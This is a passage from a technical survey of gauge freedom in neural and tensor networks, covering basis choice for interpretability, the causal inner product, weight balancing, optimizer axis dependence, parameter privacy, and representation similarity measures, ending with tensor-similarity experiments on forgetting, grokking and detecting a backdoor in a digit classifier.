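Because of the last step, a unit change along any axis has an average squared effect of 1 on the next layer's coordinates. In a linear network, the basis gives an SVD of the map, so each coordinate affects only one coordinate in the next layer.

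To separate early layers from late ones in a network with skip connections, Bushnaq and colleagues join the residual stream and the output of any parallel branch into one vector and choose a basis for it. They then measure how strongly each coordinate influences each coordinate of the next layer and delete the weakest links until performance drops, since a good basis should need few links.

They compared the basis with principal components on three kinds of model. The simplest was a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, a task that such models solve with sines and cosines of a few frequencies. Across five training runs, 14 principal components between the attention and MLP layers appeared to have no effect on later layers, compared with 3 directions of the new basis. But the new directions were more likely than principal components to represent a single frequency in only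 one run. The new basis needed fewer links across the attention layer in all five runs, but across the MLP in only three.

The results were clearer for a small ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The new basis needed fewer links in every layer and every run, and keeping about 25 between each pair of layers preserved the accuracy. It also isolated the distinction between animals and vehicles in one direction per layer, while principal components spread it over several. Setting the activation along that direction to its average for the correct category, animal or vehicle, raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. This supports the interpretation that the direction separates animals from vehicles, although the intervention gives the network part of the answer. The network was also weak, since a linear classifier on the pixels reaches about 41 percent.

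The method did not make language models easier to understand. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but so did the leading principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues found no clear meaning in most of the other directions they examined. One responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, but also to words that were neither. With either the new basis or principal components, one could delete 80 to 95 percent of the links before the loss rose by 0.1, which they consider a large increase. The new basis had a small and inconsistent advantage in GPT-2 small and a more consistent one in a model with only a million parameters. They judged that even the larger advantage would not have made the links in GPT-2 interpretable.

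They suspect the weak point was the assumption that a layer has at most as many features as dimensions. Changing the inner product can't fix that, because every basis of a d-dimensional space has d axes. They therefore planned to extend the theory to *overcomplete* sets of directions, which contain more directions than the layer has dimensions.

### The causal inner product

The meanings of words provide another way to choose an inner product at the output of a language model. The model turns a text x into a vector λ(x), and each token y in its vocabulary has an output vector γ(y). The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that replacing γ with Aγ + β and λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves these probabilities unchanged, for any invertible matrix A and any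 fixed vector β. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine an inner product.

They propose that concepts which can vary independently should be perpendicular. Gender and language are an example, because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". An inner product that makes all such pairs of concepts perpendicular is a *causal inner product*. To find one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value for one concept tells us little about the other. This leads to the formula

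⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v,

where Σ is now the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. The assumption alone does not fully determine the formula, since each concept's direction could still have its own scale factor. Setting these factors to 1 gives Σ⁻¹.

For example, suppose the four words have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), in the order above. The gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1). The cosine between them is 0.71. The covariance has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The causal inner product of the two directions is 0.

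The same matrix converts an output direction into a steering vector for λ. Multiplying the gender direction by Σ⁻¹ gives (4, −4). Adding this to λ raises the score of "queen" relative to "king" by 4 and doesn't change the score of "roi" relative to "king", so it changes the gender without changing the language. Adding the gender direction itself would also favour French. Park and colleagues prove that any causal inner product gives this conversion if there are enough independent concepts to span the space.

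This whitens the output vectors. For λ, it is also a choice based on downstream effect. A change δ in λ changes the score of token y by δᵀγ(y), and the variance of these changes over the vocabulary is δᵀΣδ. Σ is therefore the matrix G for the final scores, with every token weighted equally and the mean change subtracted, since the softmax ignores a constant added to all scores.

In tests on LLaMA-2, independent concepts were nearly perpendicular under both the ordinary dot product and the causal inner product. On Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product gave this result, as Strad summarises in *The Causal Inner Product*. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park extended the approach to more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and reported that the geometry reflects the concepts' hierarchy.

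*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* casts doubt on this evidence. It repeats the WordNet analysis with emotions and finds that the vectors for joy words are nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", also produce the reported geometry, and so do output vectors from an untrained model. Whitening pushes the vectors of different tokens towards being perpendicular, and random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, with a cosine typically about 0.02 in magnitude in 2,000 dimensions.

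The value of uᵀΣ⁻¹v is the same in every equivalent description, so the criticism does not affect the gauge argument. But it does make near-perpendicular concepts weak evidence of learned structure, unless they are closer to perpendicular than in a random baseline. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the causal inner product to study concepts across languages and treats values near zero as a sign that two concepts are separate. Its larger values are therefore more informative than those near zero.

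The success of the ordinary dot product on LLaMA-2 also needs explaining, because the loss does not favour it. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* attributes such cases to gradient descent and shows, in a simplified model, that gradient descent can make independent concepts almost perpendicular under the dot product.

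## The basis that training picks

Weight decay, the optimizer and the starting weights all tend to lead training to some weight settings rather than others that compute the same function and so have the same loss on the data. On a linear connection, weight decay fixes lengths and angles but leaves the choice of axes free. The updates made by Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, do depend on the axes.

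### Balanced weights

Weight decay adds a multiple of the summed squared weights to the training loss. For two linear layers with hidden vector h = W₁x and output W₂h, the sum is ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖². A change of basis D turns it into

‖DW₁‖² + ‖W₂D⁻¹‖² = Tr[G W₁W₁ᵀ] + Tr[G⁻¹ W₂ᵀW₂], with G = DᵀD.

D enters only through the metric G, so rotations have no effect on the sum. To find the minimum, change G from the identity to I + εS, where S is symmetric and ε is small. The sum changes by ε Tr[S(W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂)] to first order, which is zero for every S only if

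W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂.

Weights with this property are *balanced*. They give the minimum because the sum is a convex function of G.

Suppose the hidden layer is as wide as the rank of the product W₂W₁, and let the product have the SVD USVᵀ. Balanced weights then have the form W₂ = U√S O and W₁ = Oᵀ√S Vᵀ, where O is any orthogonal matrix. Each layer's singular values are the square roots of the product's, and O is the residual gauge.

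The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), for example, has singular values √45 and √5. If the first layer is the identity and the second is this matrix, the squared weights add up to 2 + 50 = 52. A QR sweep also gives 52, because it makes one layer an isometry and leaves the whole norm in the other. Balanced weights reduce the total to 2(√45 + √5) ≈ 17.9. In general, the minimum total for a given product is twice the sum of its singular values, so weight decay on the two layers penalises that sum and favours products of low rank.

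How fast training reaches balance follows from *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Let E be the derivative of the data loss with respect to the product W₂W₁, and let λ be the strength of the weight decay. Then

dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀE − λW₁ and dW₂/dt = −EW₁ᵀ − λW₂.

When we differentiate the imbalance Δ = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂, the terms with E cancel, which leaves dΔ/dt = −2λΔ. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay λ = 0.1, the imbalance halves about every 3,500 steps. Without weight decay, the imbalance never changes, so the trained weights have the same imbalance as the random initial weights. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) notes that the theory of such factored models centres on this conserved quantity.

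A ReLU unit allows only a positive rescaling. If its incoming weights (with the bias) have norm p and its outgoing weights have norm q, rescaling by c changes the sum of squared weights from p² + q² to c²p² + q²/c², which is smallest when the rescaled norms, cp and q/c, are equal. The same argument gives a condition wherever a network has continuous gauge freedom.

| Location | Condition that minimises the squared weights | Conserved without weight decay |
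|---|---|---|
| Linear connection | W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂ | W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ |
| Queries and keys, no rotary embeddings | W_Q W_Qᵀ = W_K W_Kᵀ | W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ |
| Values and outputs | W_V W_Vᵀ = W_Oᵀ W_O | W_V W_Vᵀ − W_Oᵀ W_O |
| ReLU unit | p = q | p² − q² |
| Unit in a bilinear layer | Its three weight vectors have equal norms | Differences of their squared norms |

These results assume gradient descent with an ordinary squared penalty. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the terms with E no longer cancel and the trained model may not be balanced.

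### The minimal canonical form

Acuaviva and colleagues turn the smallest-norm rule into a canonical form for tensor networks that the usual forms cannot handle. Consider a ring with the same matrices T(i) at every site. A gauge transformation replaces each T(i) with XT(i)X⁻¹, and the squared norm of the tensor is smallest when

Σᵢ T(i)T(i)ᵀ = Σᵢ T(i)ᵀT(i).

This is the same balance condition, applied to the two ends of a bond rather than to two layers. The left-canonical form would instead make the right-hand side the identity.

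Sometimes no gauge transformation reaches the minimum norm. Let T(1) have rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and let T(2) have rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). Both matrices are upper triangular, so the trace around the ring depends only on their diagonals. Choosing X = diag(ε, 1) multiplies the off-diagonal entries by ε and gives a squared norm of 2 + 2ε², which approaches 2 as ε goes to 0 but never equals it. Acuaviva and colleagues therefore also allow limits of gauge-transformed tensors. The limit has no off-diagonal entries and still represents the same states, because the entries of a state depend continuously on the tensor.

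When limits are included, every tensor has a minimal form that is unique up to unitary transformations. The definition also works for *projected entangled-pair states* (PEPS). These are the two-dimensional counterpart of matrix product states, with one tensor at each site of a grid.

Loops are one obstacle to ordinary canonical forms on a grid, and undecidability is another. No algorithm can decide, for every tensor, whether the state it generates is zero on all periodic grids. If a computable canonical form were the same for two tensors exactly when they generate the same states on all such grids, an algorithm could decide this by comparing a tensor's form with that of the zero tensor. So no such computable form exists.

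Acuaviva and colleagues avoid the contradiction by comparing tensors not only on grids but on any pattern of connections that joins left bonds to right bonds and top bonds to bottom bonds. Two tensors have the same minimal forms exactly when they generate the same state on every such pattern. One algorithm can compute a minimal form to any accuracy, but in two or more dimensions its running time grows exponentially with the bond dimension. A second algorithm avoids this growth but takes much longer when high accuracy is needed. None of the paper's four main results provides a way to truncate bonds, the main practical use of canonical forms in chains.

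For a chain with open ends, the minimal form minimises the norms of the two half-chains at each bond. This gives Vidal's form with each λ split evenly between its neighbours. For two linear layers, the result is the balanced weights. For three, it differs from what weight decay produces. If a singular value is 8, weight decay gives each layer a factor of 2, while the minimal form gives the outer layers √8 each and the middle layer 1.

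### Balancing during training

Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, adds a penalty that targets imbalance alone. For a layer of H ReLU units, it is

(λ/H) Σᵢ (log pᵢ − log qᵢ)²,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the norms of the ith unit's incoming and outgoing weights and λ now sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike weight decay, it does not depend on the overall size of the weights. Terin calls this soft gauge fixing, because the penalty pulls the weights towards a balanced representative without forcing them to reach it.

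Every function has a balanced representative where the penalty is zero, but the penalty's gradient does not move the weights exactly along the orbit. In Terin's derivation, each norm changes at a relative rate proportional to one over its square. If p = 2 and q = 1, the outgoing weights grow, in relative terms, four times as fast as the incoming weights shrink. The product pq, which should stay constant, therefore rises, and the function changes.

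Terin tested the penalty on a network with 20 hidden units that fits a noisy curve. The validation error was 0.517 without the penalty and 0.516 with λ = 0.05, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. With λ = 0.5, the error rose to 0.63. In a second test, at a learning rate of 0.02, Terin classed ordinary training as unstable and training with λ = 0.2 as stable. But ordinary training had the lower validation error, 0.521 against 0.568, and it also did better at the two lower learning rates. The experiment gives some evidence that scale imbalance affects stability, but it gives no reason to use the penalty.

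Better evidence that the choice of representative matters comes from larger models. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, took a checkpoint of a 124-million-parameter transformer and multiplied some weight matrices by constants while dividing their partners by the same constants. The validation loss barely changed at the restart, but after further training the model's perplexity was 3.78 higher than an unedited copy's. Periodically rescaling each pair to equal norms brought the perplexity to within 0.02 of the copy's.

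Gradients scale inversely to weights. Doubling a query matrix and halving its key matrix halves the query matrix's gradient and doubles the key matrix's. A gradient descent step then moves the query matrix a quarter as far relative to its size, and the key matrix four times as far. Adam cancels the change in the gradients, so its steps keep the same absolute size, but their size relative to the weights still changes.

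For example, let f = ab with loss f²/2, and start from (a, b) = (1, 1) or from (10, 0.1). The first Adam step with learning rate η subtracts η from both weights, so the two models' outputs differ by η(10 + 0.1 − 2) = 8.1η. To keep the outputs equal, the optimizer would have to make an update ten times larger when the gradient is ten times smaller. Kim proves that no standard optimizer does this with a shared learning rate.

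Kim also gives an exact remedy for restarts, which is to balance the weights and transform Adam's running averages to match. Any two checkpoints that differ only by such rescalings then continue along the same trajectory. But rebalancing barely changed the perplexity of models that had not been deliberately unbalanced.

### When spare freedom helps

Gauge freedom can also make training easier. DMRG usually finds the ground state of a chain even from a random start, although the energy is not a convex function of the tensors. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Absence of poor local minima in matrix product states*, attribute this to the movable orthogonality centre.

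Suppose the energy has a single term that acts on s neighbouring sites. With the centre at one of those sites, the isometries elsewhere cancel, and the energy depends only on the s tensors. For particles with n levels, these tensors have more free parameters than a state of s sites needs if the bond dimension exceeds

√(nˢ / (s(n − 1))).

For a term on four two-level particles, this width is √(16/4) = 2. Above it, the problem is essentially convex, and every local minimum is global.

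In practice the centre may be far from the Hamiltonian term being analysed. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any Hamiltonian, the centre's position does not change the distribution of energies at the local minima, if each minimum is weighted by how often optimization from random tensors reaches it. One can therefore analyse each term with the centre placed beside it.

Real Hamiltonians have many terms, and the argument extends to them only if the terms do not pull the state in strongly conflicting directions. Zhang and colleagues expect poor minima in the worst case, because finding the ground state of a chain can be hard even for a quantum computer. They ran simulations with 4 to 18 qubits, using random Hamiltonians constructed so that each circuit could represent the ground state exactly. Circuits equivalent to matrix product states always reached the ground-state energy, while circuits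 with a brickwork layout and a similar number of parameters got stuck well above it.

Programs can only approximate the energy of a PEPS, whose tensors form a grid. *Gauging the variational optimization of projected entangled-pair states* (2025) shows that gradient-based optimization can lower the reported energy below its true value by shifting to a gauge that makes the approximation worse. Fixing the gauge during optimization largely suppresses this error. The error doesn't arise in a chain, where the energy is computed exactly.

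### Why Adam depends on the axes

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so on the first step every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the learning rate η, whatever the gradient's size. For the gradient (4, 3), the step is −η(1, 1). In rotated axes with the first axis along the gradient, the same gradient is (5, 0) and the step is −η(1, 0), which points directly opposite the gradient. Plain gradient descent takes the same physical step in both sets of axes.

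Squaring each coordinate commutes with reorderings and sign flips, but not with other rotations. Singh characterises the update rules that respect all rotations, for rules that use only the current gradient. Let E now be the gradient of one factor of a matrix product, with one column for each hidden axis. A rotation Q of the hidden layer turns E into EQ, and the update has to rotate in the same way. This happens exactly when the update has the form

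H(EEᵀ)E,

where H is any matrix-valued function. EEᵀ is unchanged by the rotation because QQᵀ = I. Gradient descent takes H to be a constant. Muon, a newer optimizer, sets all the nonzero singular values of the update to 1, which corresponds to (EEᵀ)^(−1/2) when it has no momentum. No nonlinear function of the separate entries has this form.

To test this in a transformer, Singh trained two copies that differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The copies stayed together up to rounding error with gradient descent and with a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all weights. With ordinary Adam, they separated at the first step, and by the end of training their products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56 percent in relative norm. Adam also separated rotated copies of LoRA adapters, small low-rank matrices that people add to a model to fine-tune it.

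The axes also influence which solution training finds. Singh used nine optimizers to recover a 40 by 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it uniquely. All nine fitted the measurements, but the four rotation-equivariant optimizers came closer to the true matrix, with errors of at most 0.313. The five coordinate-wise optimizers, including Adam, had errors of at least 0.337.

Dependence on the axes is only part of the explanation. A variant of Adam that does not depend on the axes but still gives different directions different step sizes closed only about 30 percent of the gap between ordinary Adam and the shared-scale version. One coordinate-wise method recovered the matrix almost perfectly when Singh lowered its learning rate slowly enough. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) finds a related effect in linear classification, where even small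 rotations of the data can leave Adam's decision boundary further from the best one than gradient descent's is.

A *privileged basis* is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from rotated axes. In the residual stream, RMSNorm with its gains fixed at 1, weight decay and the usual Gaussian starting weights all treat every rotation alike. Plain gradient descent would then be equally likely to produce a given trained model or a rotated copy of it. Adam reduces this symmetry to reorderings and sign flips of the axes, so it could create a privileged basis.

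Quantisation methods use rotation to spread out a few very large stream coordinates. These coordinates fit this explanation, but learned gains also act on individual coordinates and could contribute. Singh's experiments demonstrate the mechanism in attention heads and adapters, but they don't show how much of the pattern in the stream it explains. A direct test would hold the gains fixed and compare Adam with its shared-scale version. Singh also cites Zhang and colleagues (2025, a different group from the physicists), who found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space. The original axes therefore help Adam, whether or not they come to mean anything.

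### What redundant parameters reveal

Redundant parameters can also contain information about the training data. *Privacy-preserving machine learning with tensor networks* (Pozas-Kerstjens, Hernández-Santana and colleagues, 2022) starts with a network that has an irrelevant input x, whose value is the same in every training example. The network multiplies x by a weight w and adds a bias b, so it can ignore x on the training data by making wx + b zero. The gradient of w is x times the gradient of b.

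Suppose training starts at w = 0.6 and b = 0.2. If x is always 1, both parameters change by the same amount and end at 0.2 and −0.2. If x is always −1, they change by opposite amounts and both end at 0.4. Anyone who sees the final parameters can tell from their signs whether x was 1 or −1.

In this example the function also reveals the secret, because the two networks respond differently to values of x that were not in the training data. A canonical form cannot hide this difference, because it can only remove information that is in the parameters but not in the function.

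To measure the leak, Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues trained models on COVID-19 records from Argentina and Colombia to predict whether a patient recovered. The irrelevant input was whether the date of the report was odd or even, and they varied how unevenly the training set was split between odd and even dates. An attacker received the parameters of many such models, each labelled with the majority value in its training set, and trained a classifier to infer the majority value for new models. The table gives the attacker's accuracy when 80 percent of the dates had the majority value.

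| Parameters the attacker sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neural network | about 78% |
| Matrix product state, as trained | about 78% |
| The same in SVD canonical form | about 56% |
| The same with the residual signs randomised | 50% (chance) |
| The same in the new canonical form | 50% (chance) |

The matrix product states predicted recovery about as well as the neural networks, and changing the gauge did not affect their predictions. Nearly all the information the attacker used was therefore in the gauge, and some of it was in the signs that the SVD leaves free.

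The new canonical form removes even the sign ambiguity, because it builds the tensors from entries of the represented array. It writes a rank-1 matrix as a column times a row, divided by the entry where they cross. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 4) and (3, 6) is the column (2, 3) times the row (2, 4), divided by 2. A gauge transformation does not change the array, so it cannot change this factorization. For wider bonds, a matrix inverse replaces the division, and the construction fails only for a set of tensors with measure zero.

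The privacy guarantee follows from having one set of canonical parameters for each function. Those parameters depend only on the function, and so does anything an attacker computes from them. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues add that the canonical form varies smoothly with the function, and conclude that an attack using only inputs and outputs is no harder than one using the parameters. But smoothness is a weak measure of difficulty, since an attacker might need a very large number of queries to reconstruct the parameters. Sorting and rescaling the units of an ordinary neural network would give the same guarantee only if no other kind of parameter change left its function the same.

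Putting a network into canonical form therefore discards a record of its training. Depending on how the network was trained, this record can include the imbalance of its starting weights, the axes Adam used for its updates, and facts about the data. A hospital publishing a model would want to erase this record, but a researcher studying how the network learned would lose evidence. The researcher can keep the original weights recoverable by storing the change-of-basis matrices with the canonical weights, since applying the inverse matrices restores the originals.

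## Measurements that survive a change of basis

A researcher can avoid choosing a basis by measuring only quantities that have the same value in every basis. These include a network's outputs and the Schmidt coefficients of a tensor network. Many standard measurements of hidden layers depend on the basis, and Cain's experiments show how much they can change while every prediction stays the same.

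### Cain's experiments

The table compares the hidden vectors before and after Cain applied an invertible matrix D to the last hidden layer and D⁻¹ to the classifier.

| Network | Mean change in cosine | Overlap of ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.133 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.050 | 0.72 |
| The same, with D's largest stretch 20 times its smallest | 0.081 | 0.63 |

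The overlap is the number of images in both lists of neighbours divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of ten that share 8.4 images have an overlap of 8.4/11.6 ≈ 0.72, so about 16 percent of the neighbours changed, not the 28 percent that Cain reports.

Whitening itself greatly distorts the trained coordinates. In the digits network, the covariance eigenvalues ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so making them equal stretches some directions about 49 times as much as others.

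Cain inserted D after the activation function, and training might never produce such changes of basis. The experiments prove that a network's outputs don't determine its cosines, but they don't measure how much cosines differ between networks produced by training.

### Which changes each measure ignores

To compare the hidden layers of two networks, researchers usually run both on the same inputs and compute a similarity score from the two sets of hidden vectors. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sorts more than 30 such scores by the transformations that leave them unchanged.

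One of the most common is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. One first subtracts the mean hidden vector in each network. For inputs s and t, let Kₛₜ be the inner product of their hidden vectors in the first network, and Lₛₜ the inner product in the second. Then

CKA = Σ Kₛₜ Lₛₜ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

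which is the cosine between K and L when one treats them as long lists of numbers. Rotating a hidden layer doesn't change its inner products, and uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same number, so neither affects CKA.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first network's coordinates and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average correlation over all pairs. An invertible change of basis changes the weights but leaves the same set of sums available, so the score stays the same.

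Kornblith and colleagues show how to turn any rotation-invariant measure into one that is invariant to all invertible linear maps. They write each network's hidden vectors as the rows of a matrix, compute its QR decomposition, and apply the measure to the two networks' Q factors. The QR step fixes the gauge up to a rotation, which doesn't change the measure's value.

Suppose four inputs produce the hidden vectors (2, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0) in one network, and a second network produces the same vectors with the second coordinate tripled. CCA gives a score of 1 and CKA gives 0.78. If the coordinates are ReLU units, the two networks can have identical outputs, because each unit in a ReLU layer can be rescaled by its own positive factor. CKA is therefore too strict here, but CCA is too lenient for a ReLU layer, because its score also stays the same when units are mixed in ways the layer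 does not allow.

| Measure | Changes of basis that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Matching individual units by their correlation | Reordering, positive rescaling of each unit |
| Distance after the best rotation (Procrustes) | Rotations and reflections |
| Cosine similarity, nearest neighbours, CKA | Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling |
| CCA | All invertible maps |
| Rank | All invertible maps |
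| Singular values of a cut, with an inner product on each side | All invertible maps on the bond |

Rank is a crude measure because it counts a direction with almost no variance as much as any other. The singular values of a cut are more informative, but defining them requires an inner product at both ends of the network.

Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a measure that ignores exactly the transformations one considers irrelevant. By this standard, CKA suits a residual stream with its gains folded in, CCA suits a linear connection, and neither suits a ReLU layer. For ReLU layers, their survey lists a version of the Procrustes distance that Godfrey and colleagues based on the group of transformations the layer allows.

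### When invariance erases real differences

A measure can also be invariant to too many transformations. If the hidden vectors of n inputs are linearly independent, an invertible matrix can map them to any other set of n linearly independent vectors. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure invariant to all invertible maps must give every such set the same score. CCA, one such measure, could not distinguish a trained network from a random one on 1,000 images and a layer 4,096 numbers wide.

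More data solves this problem, but Kornblith and colleagues also object that CCA weights all directions equally, regardless of their variance, and more data doesn't change that. A direction's variance matters in training. In a linear model, gradient descent first fits the input directions with the largest variance, and networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components. Under CCA's equal weighting, two networks that agree only in their small components can score as high as two that agree only in their large ones.

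One test of the measures used ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, each trained from a different random start. For each layer, the test checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. CKA matched layers correctly 99.3 percent of the time. Five measures based on CCA did so between 1.4 and 15.1 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. The contrast was much weaker in transformers, whose layers all have the same width. Every measure passed the test, and a version of CCA was among the best two.

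CKA is also biased upward. For two unrelated sets of n Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, it is about d/(n + d), which is one half when n equals d. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) correct for this by repeatedly shuffling the pairing of inputs between the two networks, then rescaling the score so that the 95th percentile of the shuffled results becomes zero. Researchers often report only the highest score among all pairs of layers, which favours deep models, so the correction also takes that maximum after each shuffle.

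They used the correction to test the claim that image models and language models converge on a common representation as they improve. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable models thus agree more about which inputs are neighbours, even though neighbour overlap depends on the gauge, since Cain's matrices can rearrange neighbours without affecting any output.

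Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, offer a possible reason. They first show that the hidden vectors in a two-layer linear network with the lowest possible training error can have almost any arrangement. For example, they found weights for which the vectors trace the outline of an elephant. They also changed the weights of a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

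Minimising the squared weights reduces the freedom to a rotation, and CKA is unaffected by rotations. Robustness to random noise in the weights also determines the inner products between hidden vectors, because the extra error grows with the size of the hidden vectors and the readout weights. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noise in the inputs determines them. Similar hidden layers may therefore indicate that training favoured small or noise-robust weights in both networks, rather than that the networks compute the same function.

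### Tensor similarity

To find out whether two networks compute the same function, one can skip the hidden layers altogether. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do this for networks built from products, using only the weights. Multiplying out such a network gives a polynomial for each output k,

yₖ = Σ Aₖ,ᵢ₁…ᵢₙ xᵢ₁ ⋯ xᵢₙ,

where x includes a constant 1. The tensor A is the same in every gauge, because it contains no hidden indices. But different tensors can still give the same function. For example, one can store the product x₁x₂ as a 1 in position (1, 2) or as a 1 in position (2, 1), and the cosine between these two tensors is 0. *Symmetrisation*, which averages a tensor over all orderings of its input indices, puts ½ in both positions in either case, and the cosine becomes 1.

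*Tensor similarity* is a cosine of this kind,

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, MB⟩ / √(⟨A, MA⟩ ⟨B, MB⟩),

where the metric M includes the symmetrisation. The score lies between −1 and 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it equals 1 only if one symmetrised tensor is a positive multiple of the other. Each polynomial has exactly one symmetric tensor, so a score of 1 means that the two functions are proportional. They need not be equal, and doubling all the class scores makes a classifier more confident without changing its similarity to the original.

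The simplest choice of M is symmetrisation alone. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues favour a *Gaussian metric*, for which ⟨A, MB⟩ is the average inner product of the two networks' outputs over standard normal inputs. For two quadratic functions xᵀAx and xᵀBx, where A and B are symmetric matrices, this average is

2 Tr(AB) + Tr(A) Tr(B).

For example, the similarity between x₁² and x₂² is 0 with symmetrisation alone. With the Gaussian metric it is 1/3, because both functions are never negative and so overlap on average. Under both metrics, only proportional functions score 1, but intermediate scores depend on the metric. The measure requires an inner product on the inputs and outputs, but not on the hidden layers.

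#### The recursion

The full tensor is too large to write down for a deep network, so the calculation goes layer by layer, using a Gram recursion like the one that orthogonalises bilinear networks. Let G be the matrix of inner products between the outputs of the previous layer in the two networks, starting with the identity at the input. If a unit in one network has weight vectors u and v, and a unit in the other has u′ and v′, the inner product between the units is

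(uᵀGu′)(vᵀGv′) + (uᵀGv′)(vᵀGu′).

The second term is there because u and v are interchangeable. Multiplying the matrix of these numbers by each network's output weights gives the next G, and the trace of the last G is the inner product of the two networks. A change of basis D on a bond of the first network turns G into DG and uᵀ into uᵀD⁻¹, so D cancels in the product uᵀG.

With more than one layer, this procedure symmetrises each layer separately, because full symmetrisation would require the whole tensor. A score of 1 still guarantees that the functions are proportional, but some proportional functions now score lower. For example, the two networks both return x₁²x₂², one by squaring x₁x₂ and the other by multiplying x₁² by x₂². In the first layer, the squaring network has u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), while each unit of the other has u′ = v′ = (1, 0) or u′ = v′ = (0, 1). Every term in the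 formula then contains a zero, so the score is 0, whereas the exact Gaussian average would give 1.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues state that they compare only networks with the same tree of tensors, and that full symmetrisation would break this structure. The recursion also lacks the product of traces in the Gaussian formula, so it gives a similarity of 0 instead of 1/3 between x₁² and x₂². In a post about the paper, they call the method "a very tight approximation", which may be true for typical trained networks but is not true for these examples.

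The method does not apply to softmax attention. In *Curvature Meets Bispectrum*, Wang and Wang (2026) use other gauge-invariant quantities to test whether two attention layers are equivalent. They prove for a linearised model that a geometric invariant gives a lower bound on an algebraic one, and they combine the two to speed up the test. The bound held in 98.9 percent of their tests, on models with 4 to 24 heads.

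### Experiments with tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues first tested whether tensor similarity could locate a known change. They trained a classifier with one bilinear layer on house-number images of the digits 0 to 4, then added the other digits one at a time. They then removed the 9s from the training data, which made the network forget them, and finally put them back. Tensor similarity separated the stages with 9s from those without. When restricted to the output for 9, it showed that the network that had forgotten the digit was similar to the networks that had never learned it and nearly orthogonal to those from the stages with 9s. CKA on the outputs and the cosine between weight matrices gave much weaker patterns.

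They repeated the comparison with a second network, trained from a different random start. They subtracted this network's tensor before it learned the digit 9 from its tensor afterwards to get a tensor for the change. The first network's similarity to this tensor fell when that network forgot the digit and rose again when it relearned the digit. Comparing raw weights this way would be unreliable because the two networks' units may be in different orders.

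Another network learned to add numbers modulo 113. It fitted its training examples almost immediately, and much later its accuracy on new examples jumped from chance to perfect, a delayed improvement called *grokking*. Tensor similarity divided the checkpoints into three groups, corresponding to the initial network, memorisation and the final solution. It also showed that the function kept changing after accuracy reached 100 percent. The frequencies the network used to represent numbers settled only near the end of the 100,000 training steps, when the loss also reached its minimum.

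The third experiment used a house-number classifier with a backdoor. Ten percent of the training images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label 9. The network classified 96 percent of images with the diamond as 9, and its accuracy on clean test images remained at 81 percent. The table gives the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the attack, minus the average between checkpoints on opposite sides.

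| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

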